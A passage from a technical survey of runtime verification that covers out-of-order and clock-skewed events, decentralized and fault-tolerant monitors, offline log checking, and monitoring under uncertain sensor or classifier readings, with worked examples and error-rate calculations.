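One rule required the bank to report any transaction over $2,000 within three seconds. At 100 events per second, the prototype processed a log in less than a second when the messages arrived in order, and in about two seconds at the highest variation. Another rule covered the six seconds after each transaction over $2,000. The bank had to report every transaction the same customer made in that period within three seconds of the transaction. For this rule, the running time rose rapidly with disorder,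 and memory use reached almost 1 GB at a standard deviation of only 1.

Most of this overhead came from the data in the events, because the monitor must keep separate values for different customers and transactions. With simpler rules that ignored the data, the prototype handled about ten times as many events per second, and out-of-order arrival had little effect. The prototype could keep up with hundreds to thousands of events per second, depending on the rule. MonPoly, a more heavily optimized tool, was up to a thousand times faster on comparable rules with data, but less than five times faster on rules without data.

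### When the monitor supplies the timestamps

If events carry no timestamps, the monitor can record only when each one arrives, so a late message also gets a wrong timestamp. In *Monitoring Real-Time Systems under Parametric Delay*, Fränzle, Grosen and colleagues study this problem for requirements expressed as timed automata. They note that the circuitry between a system and its monitor can cause long and variable delays.

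A constant delay does not affect measured durations, even if its length is unknown. Suppose an answer must follow its request within 5 seconds, and every message is delayed by the same fixed time plus up to 0.2 seconds. If the answer arrives 5.3 seconds after the request, the real interval was at least 5.1 seconds, which violates the limit whatever the fixed delay is. If it arrives 5.1 seconds after the request, the verdict is unknown. A check against a fixed deadline, such as 12:00, still requires a bound on the total delay.

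### Clocks on different machines

Timestamps from different machines can also disagree because the machines' clocks are not perfectly synchronized. *Predicate Monitoring in Distributed Cyber-physical Systems* (Momtaz, Basnet and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two drones whose clocks show 5 and 5.2 at the same real moment. If a monitor compares the positions that both drones recorded at "second 5", those positions are from different moments, so it can miss a violation or report one that never happened.

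Protocols such as the Network Time Protocol keep clocks close together but not equal. In a partially synchronous system, any two clocks differ by at most a known skew bound ε at any moment. Events whose timestamps differ by more than ε can therefore be ordered by timestamp. Suppose machine A records an event at time t on its clock, and machine B records another at time u on its own, with u > t + ε. When B's event happened, A's clock showed at least u − ε, which is later than t, so A's event had already happened.

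If the machines' clocks can differ by up to ε, two events with timestamps at most ε apart may have happened in either order, unless the happened-before relation determines which came first. Suppose machine A records an approval at 10.0 and machine B records a transfer at 10.3. With ε = 0.2, the approval certainly came first. With ε = 0.5, the transfer may have come first, unless B made it after receiving a message that A sent after the approval.

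To check time limits, a monitor needs a bound on each clock's difference from true time. A bound on skew alone does not limit errors in measured durations, because two clocks can agree with each other while both run slow. If every clock is within δ of true time, the skew between any two is at most 2δ.

If a clock drifts beyond the assumed bound ε, the monitor may get the order of two events wrong. A larger ε is safer but leaves more verdicts unknown, as weakening other assumptions does.

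### Searching possible timings with a solver

The number of possible orders grows quickly when many events are close together. *Distributed Runtime Verification under Partial Synchrony* (Ganguly, Momtaz and Bonakdarpour) therefore uses an SMT solver to search for these orders. *Distributed Runtime Verification of Metric Temporal Properties for Cross-Chain Protocols* (Ganguly, Xue and colleagues, 2022) extends this approach to time limits and applies it to protocols that involve several blockchains without a common clock.

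In outline, the solver looks for a real time xₑ for each event e that satisfies three kinds of constraint:

- xₑ differs from the recorded time by no more than the clocks allow.
- The times respect the order of events on each machine and the order of sending and receiving messages.
- The resulting trace violates the requirement.

If there is no solution, the requirement certainly holds. Otherwise, the monitor searches again, this time for a trace that satisfies the requirement. If it finds one, the verdict is unknown, and if not, the requirement is certainly violated.

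Suppose a request must be answered within 5 seconds. One machine records the request at 100.0 seconds and another records the answer at 104.8, with each clock within 0.2 seconds of true time. The solver can choose true times of 99.9 and 105.0, which violate the requirement, or 100.0 and 104.8, which satisfy it, so the verdict is unknown. If each clock is within 0.05 seconds of true time, the delay is at most 4.9 seconds and the requirement holds.

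The difficulty of the search depends on how the system behaves. Tekken Valapil, Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues used the solver Z3 in an earlier study, *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* (2017). They found that monitoring took less effort when machines communicated less often or their variables changed less often, and more effort when messages were slower. Artificial test data were harder than data from a program that controlled access to a shared resource, possibly because the artificial data lacked patterns that the solver could exploit.

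Later work tries to reduce the overhead. *Stream-based Decentralized Runtime Verification* (2023) presents a method for the language Lola and tests it on industrial control systems and air traffic messages. The method's complexity does not depend on the skew bound. In *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (2024), Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues argue that exact monitors for temporal logic still have significant overhead, and propose an approximate one that gives up some accuracy for speed.

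### Finding every moment when a violation was possible

Quantities such as speed or voltage change continuously, so a monitor has infinitely many moments to check rather than a list of events. Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses requirements on such quantities. Its atomic statements compare signals with thresholds, as in "speed ≥ 20", and its temporal operators have time intervals like those of MTL. *Monitoring Signal Temporal Logic in Distributed Cyber-physical Systems* (Momtaz, Abbas and Bonakdarpour, 2023) presents a monitor for STL under partial synchrony, but it determines only whether a formula holds at the start of the record.

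In *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock*, Koll and Abbas (2026) calculate every moment when a formula may have held. The user normally supplies a formula that describes a violation, so the result shows when the violation could have occurred.

They represent a possible global moment for N machines as (t₁, …, t_N, ω), where the first N numbers are local clock readings and ω is the time on an imaginary reference clock. The readings can belong to the same moment if each is within δ of ω. Koll and Abbas write ε for this bound, so two local clocks in their paper can differ by up to 2ε. The readings mark the edge of a consistent cut, which is given by a moment on each machine instead of an event.

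Suppose two drones must never be in a landing zone together. Drone 1 leaves at 5.0 and drone 2 enters at 5.15, each according to its own clock. If the clocks were exact, there would be no violation. But if each clock can be off by up to δ = 0.1, the two clocks can differ by up to 0.2, so drone 1 may still have been in the zone when drone 2 entered. Any violation must have occurred between 5.05 and 5.1 in reference time, while drone 1's clock read between 4.95 and 5.0 and drone 2's read between 5.15 and 5.2. An engineer looking for the cause therefore knows which part of each drone's log to examine.

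The monitor builds the set of possible moments from the smallest parts of the formula upwards:

- For a statement about one signal, the set contains all moments at which that machine's clock reading falls in a period when the statement is true.
- For "or", the monitor combines the two sets, and for "and" it takes their overlap.
- For F[a, b] φ, it moves the set for φ back by a to b seconds of reference time. All the local clocks must also go back, but not necessarily by equal amounts.
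- For φ U[a, b] ψ, it finds moments from which the clocks can advance to the set for ψ within the time limits, without leaving the set for φ on the way.

"Always" reduces to the last two operations. The sets are unions of polytopes, shapes with flat sides in N + 1 dimensions. For "until", the algorithm approximates these shapes with boxes and works backwards from each box in the set for ψ through neighbouring boxes. Boxes that cover the shapes give a set that may be too large, and boxes that fit inside them give one that may be too small. Using smaller boxes brings both sets as close to the correct one as the user wants.

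The method covers only part of STL. Two temporal formulas could each be true, but only under different assumptions about how the clocks advanced, and tracking all these assumptions would take a great deal of computation. Koll and Abbas therefore allow "and" only if at least one side contains no temporal operator, and "always" only in front of a formula without one. Each atomic statement can also refer to only one machine's signal, so "the drones are less than 10 metres apart" is not allowed.

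Under these limits, the formula for a violation of the request rule, F (request ∧ G[0, 5] ¬answer), is allowed if F also has a time limit, such as the length of the record. If no possible moment satisfies this formula, the rule certainly held. Showing that the rule was certainly broken would require the same calculation for the rule itself, but the rule is not allowed because it places "always" in front of another temporal operator.

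### Complexity and tests

For one "until" operator, the worst-case running time is proportional to

N · P₁ · M₁^⌊(N+1)/2⌋ + N · P₂ · M₂^⌊(N+1)/2⌋ + (R₁ + R₂)^(2N+2)

The subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the sets for φ and ψ. P is the number of polytopes, M is an upper bound on the number of flat sides, and R is the number of ridges where sides meet. The exponents grow with the number of machines, and the last one is 10 for 4 machines and 102 for 50.

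Koll and Abbas considered the exact calculation impractical and tested a simpler version that replaces each set with boxes that enclose it. This version never misses a possible violation but may report some that the clocks rule out. The test signals lasted 6 seconds and switched randomly between −1 and +1 about ten times per second. Each clock was within 0.05 seconds of the reference. The table shows how many machines the program could handle in less time than the signals lasted.

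| Formula | Machines |
|---|---|
| All signals are nonnegative at once | 57 |
| Signal 1 stays nonnegative until, within 3 seconds, a 6-second period begins in which at least one other signal is always nonnegative | 9 |
| After 1 to 2 seconds, a 3-second period begins in which at least one signal is always nonnegative | 6 |

The program handled more than 50 machines only for a formula without temporal operators. Even for that formula, with 63 machines, one group of signals took 95 seconds and another took 0.2 seconds, probably because the program can stop early when the sets for different signals do not overlap. Many random signals are rarely all nonnegative at nearly the same time, so real systems with more closely related signals could take longer.

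Larger clock errors also increased the running time, because more moments could then coincide. With four machines, the program finished in under 6 seconds for clock errors up to a limit that ranged from 0.16 to 6 seconds, depending on the formula. These speeds show that the program could keep pace with incoming data, but not that it can raise an alarm while the system runs, because it needs the complete recorded signals before it starts.

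## Monitoring by several observers with partial views

The methods in the previous section send every machine's records to one monitor, which can be impractical. Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, give the example of a car that must warn its driver when it exceeds a certain speed while the belt of an occupied seat is unfastened. The speed, seat and belt sensors belong to different components, which would have to keep sending readings to a central monitor over a bus they share with safety-critical applications. Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, in *Challenges in Fault-tolerant Distributed Runtime Verification*, add that a central monitor is a bottleneck and a single point of failure.

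When a requirement involves several components, separate monitors have to exchange either their observations or formulas they have partly evaluated. In the robot swarm of Kekatos and colleagues, monitors that each checked a single robot reported "no violation" in all nine incidents, because every violation combined events from at least two robots.

### Rewriting a formula as events arrive

Formula progression rewrites a formula after each event into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. Let P(φ) be the result of progressing φ with the current event:

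- A proposition becomes true if it holds in the current event, and false otherwise.
- P(X φ) = φ
- P(F φ) = P(φ) ∨ F φ
- P(G φ) = P(φ) ∧ G φ
- P(φ U ψ) = P(ψ) ∨ (P(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ))

For "and", "or" and "not", the monitor progresses each part and applies the same operator to the results. For example, the traffic light requirement G (red → X green) becomes "green ∧ G (red → X green)" after a red event. This reverts to the original formula if the next event is green and becomes false if it is yellow.

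A trace satisfies φ exactly when the part after its first event satisfies P(φ), so when progression yields true or false, that verdict is correct. Bauer and Falcone state that progression also finds every definite verdict of the three-valued semantics. That holds only if the monitor recognizes formulas that every trace satisfies and formulas that no trace satisfies. For example, no trace satisfies F p ∧ G ¬p, but an event without p leaves this formula unchanged. A monitor that only applies the progression rules therefore never reports "false" on a trace without p.

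### Passing formulas between monitors

Suppose each component has its own monitor, and no two monitors observe the same proposition. In Bauer and Falcone's algorithm, every monitor starts with the full requirement. When a monitor cannot observe a proposition p, it replaces p with Y p ("p held one step ago") rather than treating p as false, and another monitor can check Y p at the next step. Each further step adds another Y, so Yᵐ p means that p held m steps ago.

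At each step, every monitor does the following:

1. Read the local event, and join any formulas that have arrived from other monitors to its own with "and".
2. Progress the result. If it contains a question about an earlier value of a local proposition, look up the answer in the stored events.
3. If the result is true or false, report it.
4. If the result still contains questions about other monitors' propositions, send the whole formula to the monitor that can answer the oldest one, and keep nothing. Otherwise, keep the formula.

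An airlock, for example, has two doors that must never be open at the same time. Monitor A observes whether the outer door is open (a), and monitor B observes whether the inner door is open (b). The requirement is φ = G ¬(a ∧ b).

| Step | Outer door | Inner door | Result at A | Result at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | closed | ¬Y b ∧ φ, sent to B | φ |
| 2 | open | open | nothing to check | ¬Y a ∧ φ, sent to A |
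| 3 | closed | closed | false | nothing to check |

At step 1, the outer door is open, so A needs B's reading of the inner door. B observes that the inner door is closed, which rules out a violation at that step. At step 2, B looks up its step 1 reading to answer A's request, but the inner door is now open, so B needs A's reading for step 2. A looks up that reading at step 3 and reports the violation, one step after it happened. The monitors have sent two messages, compared with six if both had sent every reading to a separate central monitor.

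### Delay, message counts and lost messages

Bauer and Falcone prove that with n monitors, one of them reaches a definite verdict at most n steps after a central monitor with instant access to all events would. Each monitor has to store only its last n events. The bound holds because the monitors always work on the oldest unresolved question first.

In simulations with three components, the algorithm sent about a quarter as many messages for randomly generated formulas as a central design in which every component sends a message at every step. For common LTL patterns, it sent 4% to 22% as many, with an average delay of 0.26 to 0.63 steps. The message counts don't account for message length, and a partly evaluated formula can be much longer than a sensor reading. A central design in which components sent only changes would also need fewer messages than the one in the comparison.

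Later methods fix in advance the order in which monitors communicate. *Efficient Decentralized LTL Monitoring Framework Using Tableau Technique* (2018) ranks the monitors by how many of the formula's propositions they observe, or by how many branches they affect in a graph built from the formula. *Efficient LTL Decentralized Monitoring Framework Using Formula Simplification Table* (2018) derives the order from a table of progression steps. The RV 2026 conference programme lists another paper on distributed monitoring of temporal logic, *Logical Compression*.

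All of Bauer and Falcone's guarantees assume a synchronous bus, on which every message arrives by the next step. A single lost message can permanently disable the monitors. If B's message at step 2 is lost, both monitors have nothing left to check, and neither will report this violation or any later one. The algorithm never gives a wrong verdict in this case, but its silence looks the same as an ordinary "unknown".

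### Three layouts

Decentralized monitors usually follow one of three layouts. They differ in what the monitors send and therefore in what a lost message does.

| Layout | What the monitors send | Effect of a lost message |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | all observations, to one monitor | a gap in that monitor's record |
| Migration | the partly evaluated formula, to the monitor that can continue with it | possibly no monitoring at all afterwards |
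| Choreography | verdicts on parts of the formula, to the monitor responsible for the larger part | the larger part may stay unknown |

Bauer and Falcone's algorithm is a form of migration that starts with a copy of the formula at every monitor. Choreography works well if each part of the requirement concerns one component. For example, if two machines must both eventually finish a backup (F a ∧ F b), each monitor can check its own half, and B needs to send only one message, when its backup finishes. The airlock requirement can't be split this way, so B would have to report every change of its door.

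Orchestration sends the most messages, but it is the easiest layout to protect against loss because the central monitor can mark gaps in its record and handle them with the methods described earlier. *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications* (2018) maps three existing algorithms into one framework and introduces THEMIS, a tool for simulating and comparing such designs.

### Monitors that can crash

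Most research on distributed monitoring assumes that machines do not crash and that the network does not lose, duplicate, reorder or corrupt messages, according to *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018). Without a common clock or a limit on delays, a monitor cannot distinguish a crashed monitor from a slow one, so if it waits for a missing observation, it might wait forever.

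Bonakdarpour and colleagues describe a simple model of this situation. Between two states of the system, each monitor observes part of the current state, writes what it observed to a shared memory, reads what the others wrote, and gives a verdict. Each monitor runs at its own speed, and any number of them may crash. The monitors cannot always agree on a common view of the state, because that would solve the consensus problem, which is impossible in this model. The same limits apply to monitors that exchange messages if fewer than half of them can fail, because they can simulate a shared memory.

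Some monitors will therefore give different verdicts on the same state. This is acceptable if someone who collects the verdicts can still work out the right answer. At a minimum, no set of verdicts that the monitors give in a correct state can also occur in an incorrect one. Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers proved in 2014 that more complex requirements need more distinct verdicts, which they call opinions.

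Even one request and one acknowledgment require three opinions. Suppose the state is correct if both events have occurred or neither has. Monitor 1 observes only the request and monitor 2 only the acknowledgment. Each monitor either finishes or crashes before it writes anything, and an event that no monitor has reported counts as absent. Two opinions, "yes" and "no", then lead to a contradiction:

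1. Monitor 1 may be the only one running. The state is correct without a request and incorrect with one, so the monitor must answer differently in the two cases, say "yes" and "no". The set {yes} now means "correct" and {no} means "incorrect". Monitor 2 must therefore also answer "yes" if it is alone without an acknowledgment, and "no" if it is alone with one.
2. Suppose both events have occurred and monitor 1 finishes before monitor 2 writes anything. Monitor 1 answers "no", as it would if it were alone. The state is correct, so the final set cannot be {no}. It must be {yes, no}, which therefore also means "correct".
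3. Suppose only the request has occurred and monitor 2 finishes first. It answers "yes", as it would if it were alone. The final set is {yes} or {yes, no}. Both mean "correct", but the state is incorrect.

Further rounds of communication do not help, because a monitor that finishes before the other starts has nothing more to read. With three possible opinions, each monitor can report how many of the two events it has observed or read about. The verdict is "incorrect" if the highest number reported is 1, and "correct" if it is 0 or 2. This works because the last monitor to write can read everything the others have written.

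The extra opinion is needed only because a monitor may be missing. If all monitors always finished, two opinions would be enough for any such condition on a single state. A monitor would answer "no" only if it had read every observation and found the state incorrect. The last monitor to write always reads every observation, so an incorrect state would always get at least one "no".

### How the number of opinions grows

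In the example, the answer changes twice as a monitor learns more. It is "correct" with no events, "incorrect" with only the request, and "correct" again with both the request and the acknowledgment. A requirement's alternation number is the greatest possible number of such changes within one state. It is 1 for "always p" and 4 for two separate pairs of requests and acknowledgments.

For every k, there is an LTL formula with alternation number k that monitors cannot check with fewer than k + 1 opinions. Even four opinions are too few for two pairs of requests and acknowledgments, so splitting "unknown" into "presumably true" and "presumably false" is not always enough. However, 2⌈k/2⌉ + 4 opinions are enough for any LTL formula with alternation number k, and a program can build the monitors from the formula. Their collected opinions determine which of the four verdicts (true, presumably true,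 presumably false or false) a central monitor would have given on the same observations.

These results assume that all surviving monitors finish before the system changes state, so they can share what they have learned about earlier states and only the current state is in doubt. A fast system may change state before they finish. The results also assume that the monitors' observations may be incomplete but are never false. *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults* (2026) considers the harder case of participants that can behave arbitrarily, and *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (2025) studies what asynchronous monitors can decide despite faults.

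Whoever combines the opinions must receive all of them. In the example with both events, monitor 1 may report opinion 1 and monitor 2 may report opinion 2. If monitor 2's report is lost, the recipient has only opinion 1, which falsely indicates a violation. Over an unreliable network, the recipient therefore still needs a separate "unknown" answer.

### Observers that leave or lose their coordinator

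In Kekatos and colleagues' design, a single final monitor gives the verdict, which avoids conflicting verdicts. Each robot sends its events to its group's coordinator, which evaluates any requirement that concerns only that group and forwards the remaining evidence to the final monitor.

This hierarchy can hide losses if the coordinators number the events. When an attacker destroys a coordinator that has not yet forwarded everything, its successor starts a new sequence, and neither sequence contains a gap. In one test, the final monitor wrongly reported "no violation" for the remaining 22 time steps of the mission. When the robots numbered their own events, the next message revealed the gap, but by then the monitor had been wrong for 7 steps. The error disappeared only when each verdict applied to the latest moment up to which every robot's record was certainly complete, which was on average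 4.3 steps in the past.

Numbering the events shows that some were lost but does not restore them. To make recovery possible, the robots must keep their events until the final monitor confirms receipt. In tests where they deleted events as soon as the coordinator confirmed receipt, the verdict for the affected period stayed unknown in all six runs.

A silent robot may also have left the group. Suppose each robot must observe one sector. If a robot has left, nobody is observing its sector, which is a violation, but if an attacker is blocking its messages, it may still have observed the sector. Even a perfect test of which robots are reachable cannot tell these cases apart, so robots must announce their departure in a numbered event.

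Kekatos and colleagues compared three ways of handling silent robots in six simulated missions. A monitor that treated silent robots as departed wrongly reported "no violation" 24 times, presumably because it dropped their sectors from the requirement. A monitor that treated them as present left 27 verdicts unknown even though a departure had already settled them. A monitor that used departure events made neither mistake.

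### Checking local logs when some components are unobserved

If verdicts are not urgent, an analyst can collect the local logs after the run and compare them with a model of the whole exchange. *Dealing with observability in interaction-based Offline Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (Mahe, Bannour and colleagues, 2022) uses interaction models, which resemble sequence diagrams. They show which messages each component sends to which others, and can include choices, loops and parallel parts. The method needs no common clock and allows logging to stop at different times on different components.

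In one example, a publisher sends messages to a broker, which forwards them only after a subscriber has subscribed. Suppose nobody observes the subscriber, the publisher's log contains one sent message, and the broker's log contains one received subscription. Although the system is working correctly, these two events alone cannot be the beginning of any run, because the subscriber must send the subscription before the broker can receive it.

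The algorithm searches for a way to match the logs to the model, using these rules:

1. If the next event in some log is one that the model allows next, remove it from the log and advance the model.
2. If a component's log is empty, remove this component from the logs and from the model.
3. If all logs are empty, report "pass".
4. If no log is empty and the model allows none of the next events, give up this attempt and try another.

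In the example, the algorithm first removes the subscriber, so the model allows the broker to receive a subscription that nobody sent. It then matches the publisher's message and the subscription, and the logs pass. The search may need several attempts. If the algorithm assumes that the broker receives the message before the subscription, it gets stuck, because the broker's log starts with the subscription. If every attempt fails, the verdict is "fail".

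Mahe and colleagues prove that the logs pass exactly when each can be extended at the end so that together they form a run of the model. A "fail" verdict therefore proves a deviation from the model, while "pass" means only that at least one such extension complies. Some errors can still be detected when a component's log is missing. For example, if the log shows that the broker began by receiving a message and immediately forwarding it, the logs fail even without the subscriber's log, because the broker's log should contain a subscription first.

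Mahe and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard by translating logical formulas into logs and models. Each clause of the formula becomes a component whose log contains one received message. For each variable, the model contains a choice between two groups of messages, one for the clauses satisfied when the variable is true and one for those satisfied when it is false. The logs pass exactly when some combination of choices delivers a message to every clause, which means that the corresponding truth values satisfy the formula.

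The researchers tested their tool, HIBOU, on four models from the literature, including a protocol for buying books and one for uploading data to a server. They generated correct logs, cut them short at random and then introduced errors by swapping events, exchanging the logs of components or inserting extra events. The tool accepted the shortened logs and identified the altered ones that did not match the model.

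The method handles logs that stop early or are missing altogether, but not logs with gaps in the middle. If the broker's log is missing the received subscription but still has the forwarded messages after it, the algorithm reports a deviation that never happened.

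## Requirements over propositions that are themselves uncertain

A trace can be complete and in the right order and still leave a requirement in doubt, because the facts at each step are only estimates. A camera records every frame, but software has to estimate whether a frame shows a pedestrian. A log contains every message, but a classifier has to judge whether a message discloses private data. Monitors describe such uncertain propositions in three main ways:

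- **An interval of values.** A speed reading of 19.8 ± 0.5 means a speed between 19.3 and 20.3, so "the speed is at least 20" may be true or false.
- **A set of indistinguishable propositions.** A camera detects a mark on a barrel, but the mark could be a cut or a rust stain.
- **A probability.** A detector reports "a pedestrian is present" with probability 0.8.

Intervals and sets can support definite verdicts because they rule out some possibilities, but a probability strictly between 0 and 1 rules out none, so any definite verdict based on it could be wrong.

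### Intervals and shared errors

If x is in [1, 2], plain interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−1, 1], although the result is always 0. As in the earlier example of processor loads, interval arithmetic does not account for the fact that both occurrences of x have the same value.

The solution is to write x as 1.5 + 0.5e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The subtraction then cancels e and gives exactly 0. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty*, use such "slack variables" in RLola, an extension of the stream language Lola. They use one variable throughout the trace for a sensor's calibration error, which is the same for every reading, and a new variable at each reading for random noise, which differs each time.

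Suppose a thermometer has a calibration error of up to 0.5 degrees and noise of up to 0.1, and it shows 20 degrees and later 21. The calibration error cancels in the difference, so the temperature rose by between 0.8 and 1.2 degrees. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range, from a fall of 0.2 degrees to a rise of 2.2.

### Keeping the dependence in limited memory

A monitor that adds up readings accumulates new variables. In one example, neither coordinate of a factory robot may exceed 4. The monitor calculates the robot's position from its acceleration, direction and the time between readings, so the calculated position includes every past measurement error.

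The possible positions form a zonotope, the set of all points

(x, y) = c + e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + … + eₖgₖ, with every eᵢ between −1 and 1.

Here c is the centre, and each vector gᵢ, called a generator, gives the effect of one error on both coordinates. If there are too many generators, the monitor replaces the zonotope with a larger one that has the same centre and fewer generators. Girard's method, one of those Finkbeiner and colleagues tested, keeps some generators and encloses the rest in a box.

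Suppose two values, a and b, share one large error of up to 0.3 and 49 small ones that add up to at most 0.1. Their centres are 1 and 2, so b − a is exactly 1. The monitor replaces the small errors with one new variable for each value:

a = 1 + 0.3e₁ + 0.1f

b = 2 + 0.3e₁ + 0.1h

It now needs 3 variables instead of 50 and bounds b − a between 0.8 and 1.2, whereas interval arithmetic would give bounds of 0.2 and 1.8.

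The user chooses what share of the range of possible values must lie above the limit before the monitor raises an alarm. With a very low threshold, the monitor reports nearly every possible violation, and with a threshold of 100%, it reports only violations that are certain. The approximation enlarges the zonotope, which widens the range equally on both sides and so moves the share above the limit towards one half. With a threshold of up to 50%, the approximation therefore never misses an alarm that the exact calculation would raise, and with a threshold of at least 50%, it never adds one. Finkbeiner and colleagues call the absence of missed alarms "soundness". The share is not a probability, because many independent errors rarely reach their extremes together.

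In the robot example, with a threshold of 1%, the false-alarm rate was 6.57% when the monitor enclosed everything in a box and 2.54% with Girard's method. All methods took less than 100 microseconds per event with a limit of 50 variables.

More exact arithmetic does not always change the verdict. On data from a car emissions test, RLola was faster than UnaaLola, an earlier tool based on a constraint solver, but reached the same verdicts. Finkbeiner and colleagues suspect that most of the uncertainty came from "if" conditions. When an uncertain value determines which of two calculations applies, RLola merges both results into one interval and so loses information about how the result depends on uncertain values.

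### Propositions that a monitor cannot tell apart

An ordinary monitor treats any proposition missing from an event as false, even if the system failed to detect it. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) corrects this, using the example of a rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste and whose monitor sometimes cannot distinguish a cut from a rust stain.

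The method puts such propositions into a group. An event marks the group as true if all its members are true, and as false if all are false. For example, if a barrel has a cut but no rust, the event marks the group as neither true nor false. The monitor then checks a version of the requirement in which the group replaces each of its members.

Suppose the requirement is F (cut ∧ X warning), which means that at some point the rover finds a cut and gives a warning at the next step. If it does so for a barrel without rust, a monitor with full information reports "true". The monitor with groups cannot confirm that there was a cut, but it cannot rule one out either, so it will never be able to establish a violation. To express such cases, Ferrando and Malvone use six verdicts:

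| Verdict | What the monitor may still be able to establish |
|---|---|
| True | satisfaction, in every continuation |
| False | violation, in every continuation |
| Undefined | nothing, in any continuation |
| Unknown, but never false | satisfaction or nothing |
| Unknown, but never true | violation or nothing |
| Unknown | satisfaction, violation or nothing |

The verdict in the example is "unknown, but never false". Ferrando and Malvone prove that the verdicts "true" and "false" always agree with those of a monitor with full information.

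However, the method is imprecise. In a group of two, both marks are missing only if exactly one proposition is true, so "cut or rust" must hold at that step. The monitor still treats it as undefined because the rewritten formula refers only to the group. Taleb's multi-traces, which list the possible combinations at each step, would preserve this information.

### How errors accumulate over a run

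Suppose a detector raises a false alarm with probability 1% at each step, independently of the other steps. The probability that it raises none in a clean run of 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A monitor that uses this detector to check "the assistant never discloses private data" therefore reports a violation in about 63% of clean runs of that length.

If 1 run in 100 contains a violation and the detector always finds it, the monitor flags about 6,380 of 10,000 runs. Only 100 of these, or 1.6%, contain a violation. To limit false alarms to 1% of clean runs, the detector would need an error rate of about 0.01% per step.

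The same errors make an "eventually" requirement too easy to satisfy. If a person must approve an action at some point, and a classifier wrongly detects approval at 1% of steps, then 63% of 100-step runs in which nobody approved the action will still pass the check.

Requiring two detections in a row reduces the false-alarm rate for a 100-step run from 63% to about 1%, but only if the errors are independent. A poster that looks like a pedestrian can cause the same error in many successive frames. The stricter rule also misses violations that last only one step.

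### Combining probabilities when the dependence is unknown

Multiplying two probabilities is correct only if the propositions are independent. If their dependence is unknown, the probability of "A and B" still has firm bounds:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The upper bound holds because A and B cannot both be true more often than either one is. For the lower bound, "A and B" fails only if A or B fails, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the two failure probabilities. If a pedestrian is present with probability 0.9 and the car is moving with probability 0.8, both are true with probability between 0.7 and 0.8, while multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.72.

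If propositions A and B each have probability 0.5, the probability that both hold is between 0 and 0.5. If B means "not A", that probability is 0, but multiplying gives 0.25 because it assumes A and B are independent, the same mistake as treating the two occurrences of x in x − x as independent.

The probability of "A or B" is at least the larger of the two individual probabilities and at most their sum, capped at 1. If the dependence between false alarms at different steps is unknown, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per step could therefore have a false-alarm rate anywhere from 1% to 100% for a run of 100 steps. The rate is 1% if all the false alarms occur in the same runs, and 100% if every clean run contains exactly one. Narrower bounds require a model of the dependence, such as a hidden Markov model.

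The bounds are valid only if the individual probabilities are correct. With a calibrated detector, a pedestrian is present in 80% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 0.8. If a detector reports 0.9 but a pedestrian is present in only 70% of such cases, the correct lower bound for "a pedestrian is present and the car is moving" is 0.5 instead of 0.7.

Calibrated probabilities can also be added up to estimate the number of violations, even if the steps depend on each other. A hundred messages that each have a 1% probability of disclosing private data contain one disclosure on average. But calibrated probabilities alone are not enough to tell whether the disclosures are spread over many runs or concentrated in a few.

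### Separating weak evidence from conflicting evidence

A probability of 0.5 can mean that there is no evidence or that there is strong evidence on both sides. Herd, Kelly and Stolle (2026), in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, keep these cases apart by using three numbers that add up to 1. For r observations in favour and s against, they are

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

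With no observations, the uncertainty is 1. With 49 on each side, belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and the uncertainty is 0.02.

The user must choose how the temporal operators combine this evidence over time. If ten camera frames each count as one independent observation of a pedestrian, the belief is 10/12, or 0.83. If the frames all show the same scene and the user averages them instead, the belief stays at 1/3, the value for a single frame.

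In this version of the logic, "always" means that the evidence as a whole supports the proposition, so many steps of compliance can outweigh one clear violation. This may suit a question such as whether an obstacle is present, but not a ban on disclosing private data, where a single disclosure matters.

### Error bounds from held-out data

Another approach measures the error for the whole requirement, which avoids combining errors from individual steps. Conformal prediction does this with data not used to train the predictor. Researchers have applied it to predictive monitoring, which estimates from the trace so far whether the rest of the run will satisfy the requirement.

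For STL, a logic for signals such as speed, the method uses robustness, a number that measures by how much a formula holds or fails. For "speed ≥ 20", robustness is the speed minus 20. "Not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. "Always" takes the smallest value in its time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. The formula holds if the result is positive and fails if it is negative.

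A basic version works as follows:

1. Train a program on one set of runs to predict the robustness of the requirement.
2. Apply it to K other runs, and subtract the actual robustness from the predicted one each time.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate δ, sort the K differences, and let q be the one at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
4. In a new run, subtract q from the predicted robustness. If the result is positive, report that the requirement will hold.

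With K = 99 and δ = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest difference. The new run's difference is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the other 99, so it is at most q with probability at least 90%.

Suppose a drone must stay at least 2 metres from a wall, and the program predicts a smallest distance of 2.8 metres, so the predicted robustness is 0.8. If q is 0.5, the actual robustness is at least 0.3 at this confidence level, and the monitor reports that the requirement will hold. If q is 1, the lower bound is −0.2, so the verdict is unknown.

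The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) defines as all orders of the values being equally likely. Independent runs of the same system under the same conditions are exchangeable, but successive steps of one run usually are not, so the calibration data should consist of separate runs.

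The 90% also applies to all runs together, not separately to those the monitor approves. If the bound is wrong for 100 of 1,000 runs and the monitor approves 200, all 100 could be among those 200.

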